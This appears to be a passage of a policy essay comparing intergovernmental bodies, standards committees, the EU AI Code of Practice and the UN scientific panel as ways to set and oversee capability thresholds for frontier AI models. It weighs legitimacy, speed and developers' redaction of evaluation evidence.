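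The United States might stay out anyway. In September 2026, President Trump had several technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Trager and colleagues would let a smaller group of countries start without the rest. Those countries could refuse to import uncertified products, but they would be making rules for developers in countries whose citizens had no say.

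The strongest evidence against an expert body is the secrecy of ICAO's environmental committee. An AI body would have better excuses for secrecy, since a published account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. That risk would justify withholding the details of the attack, but not the proposed threshold, the reasons for it or the names of the governments that supported it. The founders could publish the draft standards, as the IAEA does.

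### What a standards committee would offer

A standards committee like JTC 21 gives some outsiders a better chance to take part, through its public enquiry and the EU-funded experts of consumer groups and trade unions.

The companies still have much more money. This matters less in an ordinary standards committee, because manufacturers compete with one another and their customers have different interests. If an oven maker proposes a test that only its own ovens can pass, other oven makers will oppose it. Belfield thinks frontier regulation could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. All of them might want a high threshold, and no other business taking part would have the evidence to contradict them. Giving civil society more seats would help less than usual if its representatives could not see the test results.

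Consensus standards also raise the problem of private law. Defenders of JTC 21 can point out that the Commission can reject a standard and the Court of Justice can interpret one, but those controls belong to the EU, not to the committee. If ISO wrote a worldwide standard on dangerous models, there would be no global commission to review it or global court to interpret it. The case for JTC 21 is therefore weaker when applied to consensus standards in general.

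People also object to paying to read rules that protect them. Free access removes that objection, but if the AI companies replaced the lost sales revenue, outsiders would have more reason to distrust the standard.

Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off in which private bodies tend to be quicker and more effective, while broad intergovernmental ones tend to be more legitimate. The organisations compared here do not show the expected difference in speed. An ICAO standard typically takes about two years, while a European standard takes six on average. Choosing a private committee may therefore mean giving up a public mandate without getting the rule any sooner.

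### Thin consent and thick consensus

The legal scholars Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters argued in 2014 that a standard can be more legitimate than a treaty. International law requires little of a treaty except that states agree to it, so two unelected leaders could make a valid one in five minutes behind closed doors. Pauwelyn and his colleagues called this "thin" consent and contrasted it with the "thick" consensus that good standards bodies aim for, which depends on a respected organisation, an open and balanced procedure, and a text that stands up to scrutiny and that people accept because it works. They also complained that treaties are hard to revise and that a single state can block one.

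Other scholars also have doubts about consent. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) questions the common view that consent is valuable because it protects sovereignty and expresses the will of states. *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations* (Besson and Martí) proposes combining several kinds of representation so that publics could take part as equals.

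Pauwelyn and his colleagues showed that consensus can be thicker than consent, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. At a 2010 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, civil society, business, governments and technical experts each made up between 21% and 24% of the participants. But the forum makes no binding decisions, so no group had much to gain by sending more people. Attendance would probably be less balanced if participants were setting a threshold that could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

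They also described how drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote international guidance on clinical trials by consensus, without including patients' groups. The guidance allowed companies to give some patients a placebo even when a proven treatment existed. Companies often ran such trials in developing countries, where existing drugs could have saved patients who died. The organisation that issued the guidance removed the industry's veto in 2012.

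The comparison with treaties is also slightly unfair, because it sets the best standards bodies against the worst treaties. ICAO's procedure requires much more than a five-minute agreement. JTC 21's consensus falls short of the ideal, since the public cannot find out whom its experts work for and only European bodies vote.

Pauwelyn and his colleagues think that when a standard has legal effects without governments' consent, its procedure must meet a stricter test than a treaty's. By that reasoning, JTC 21 needs to be more open than ICAO to be equally legitimate. It holds a public enquiry, which helps, but it keeps its minutes and membership list private.

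### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has tried a mixture of the two methods. The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and provides for a code of practice that explains how. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published three drafts for comment and a final version in July 2025, two months late but only about ten months after they started.

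The code is the best evidence that wide consultation need not take years. The chairs wrote the text, so they could consider objections without having to resolve every sustained one. Outsiders could also read successive drafts and see what had changed, which ICAO does not usually allow.

Taking part did not guarantee influence, though. AI companies had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The final version dropped it and named four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over these. Civil society groups objected at the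 time but did not manage to reverse the change.

The chairs were independent of the companies but depended on the Commission, which had appointed them and organised the process. The Commission and representatives of the member states then judged whether the code was adequate. The companies also had leverage because signing was voluntary, so a chair who wanted a strict rule had to consider how many would refuse. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

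The code comes close to the hypothetical threshold rule. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define their own levels of dangerous capability and may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, though the Commission can challenge their reasoning. The chairs thus produced a good procedure for managing risk but left developers much of the decision about how much risk is acceptable.

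### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommended a list of candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it in February 2026. The selection had to take account of expertise, gender and geography, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

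Under this arrangement, experts from countries without leading AI companies sit on the panel by right, while governments cannot send their own delegates. The Secretary-General strongly influences who gets in. That is probably better than letting 193 governments bargain over each seat, but much depends on who holds the office.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A similar vote would leave a serious gap for an AI safety body, because the United States has more leading developers than any other country and could decline to cooperate.

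The panel avoids some disputes because it does very little governing. It summarises research on non-military AI, and its reports must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Governments discuss the results at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Companies, academics and civil society also attended the July 2026 meeting in Geneva, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). This division of labour is sensible. For example, the panel could report how often current models break into test networks, and governments could debate whether 10% was too often. But the panel cannot make companies hand over their results, so it may know less than they do about the most advanced models.

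### Rapid change and private evidence

Aviation experts who spend two years on a rule can usually assume that aircraft will change little in that time. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

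If that pace continued and other companies matched it, models would improve as much during a two-year ICAO procedure as they used to in four years. In the time it takes to develop an average European standard, they would improve as much as they used to in 12 years. The test networks in the hypothetical rule might become too easy before the rule took effect, in which case nearly every new model would exceed the threshold.

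Thresholds based on computing power go out of date too. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licensing any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. A year later Belfield used a threshold 100 times theirs, which he called the emerging standard. GPT-4, a 2023 model, had already used about 20 times the threshold Trager and colleagues suggested. They had expected the number to need adjusting, but a body that takes two years to amend a standard would struggle to keep up.

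Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is plausible, and publishing such information could even make the technology more dangerous. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, because no second laboratory can repeat the analysis as foreign laboratories did with the water from Fukushima.

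The terms were better than total secrecy because they let outsiders see where the gaps were. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what the public can miss. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated that one important indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that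 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A rule with a 10% threshold would produce many close cases like this one. The developer would run the test, choose how to interpret an ambiguous result and decide how much to tell the public. A standards committee has no power to demand the underlying data. An intergovernmental body could get the data through national regulators if its treaty allowed it, which is probably the strongest practical argument for such a body. The same power would worry governments that suspect rivals of using inspections to steal secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave most inspections of companies to national regulators. But foreigners would have to trust a regulator that might want to protect its own country's industry.

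### Features that would change the comparison

A duty to publish reasons would improve an ICAO-style body more than it would improve a standards committee that already consults the public on its drafts. For the hypothetical rule, the body could publish the effects it expected from thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, including how many attacks each might prevent and which users would lose access. It could also record which experts disagreed and why. A committee like JTC 21 should publish the same analysis and name its members' employers.

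A duty to answer comments would matter most if it covered the public. The IAEA's staff already prepare a table of responses to governments' comments, and an AI body could include responses to everyone else's. This would make it harder for the experts to ignore a good objection, though it would not force them to change the rule.

Public-interest groups also need money. A levy on developers could pay for experts chosen by consumer groups, trade unions and countries without leading AI companies. An independent fund should distribute the money, as the foundation does for accounting standards, so that companies could not withhold it from their critics. The experts would also need access to confidential test results to follow the discussions properly.

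An independent party should decide what a company may redact. Under METR's arrangement, the company decided this itself. A treaty body could give the decision to a small panel with security clearance, which would let the company protect its methods but not hide a test score just because it was embarrassing. Neither the UN's scientific panel nor JTC 21 has the legal power to impose such a review.

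An expiry date would stop an old threshold from staying in force just because nobody reviewed it. The rule could lapse after 18 months unless the council renewed it, so states would have to vote again with newer evidence. However, a minority of governments could then remove a useful protection by refusing to renew it. The founders could reduce that risk by keeping the old rule in force for six months after a failed vote while governments negotiated a replacement. Standards committees usually take years, so an 18-month limit would be impractical for a whole standard, though it might work for a single number in it.

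Parliaments would gain the most from seeing the threshold before anyone votes on it. Governments could be required to send their legislatures the draft, their intended vote and their reasons 60 days before the vote, which would fit within ICAO's three-and-a-half-month comment period for states. In the EU, the Commission could put the threshold in its request for a standard and ask the European Parliament to approve it, leaving JTC 21 to design the test. Consultation and funded seats could give a treaty body most of the openness of a standards committee. Wider consultation cannot give a committee a public mandate, but elected politicians can make the most political decision, setting the threshold, themselves.
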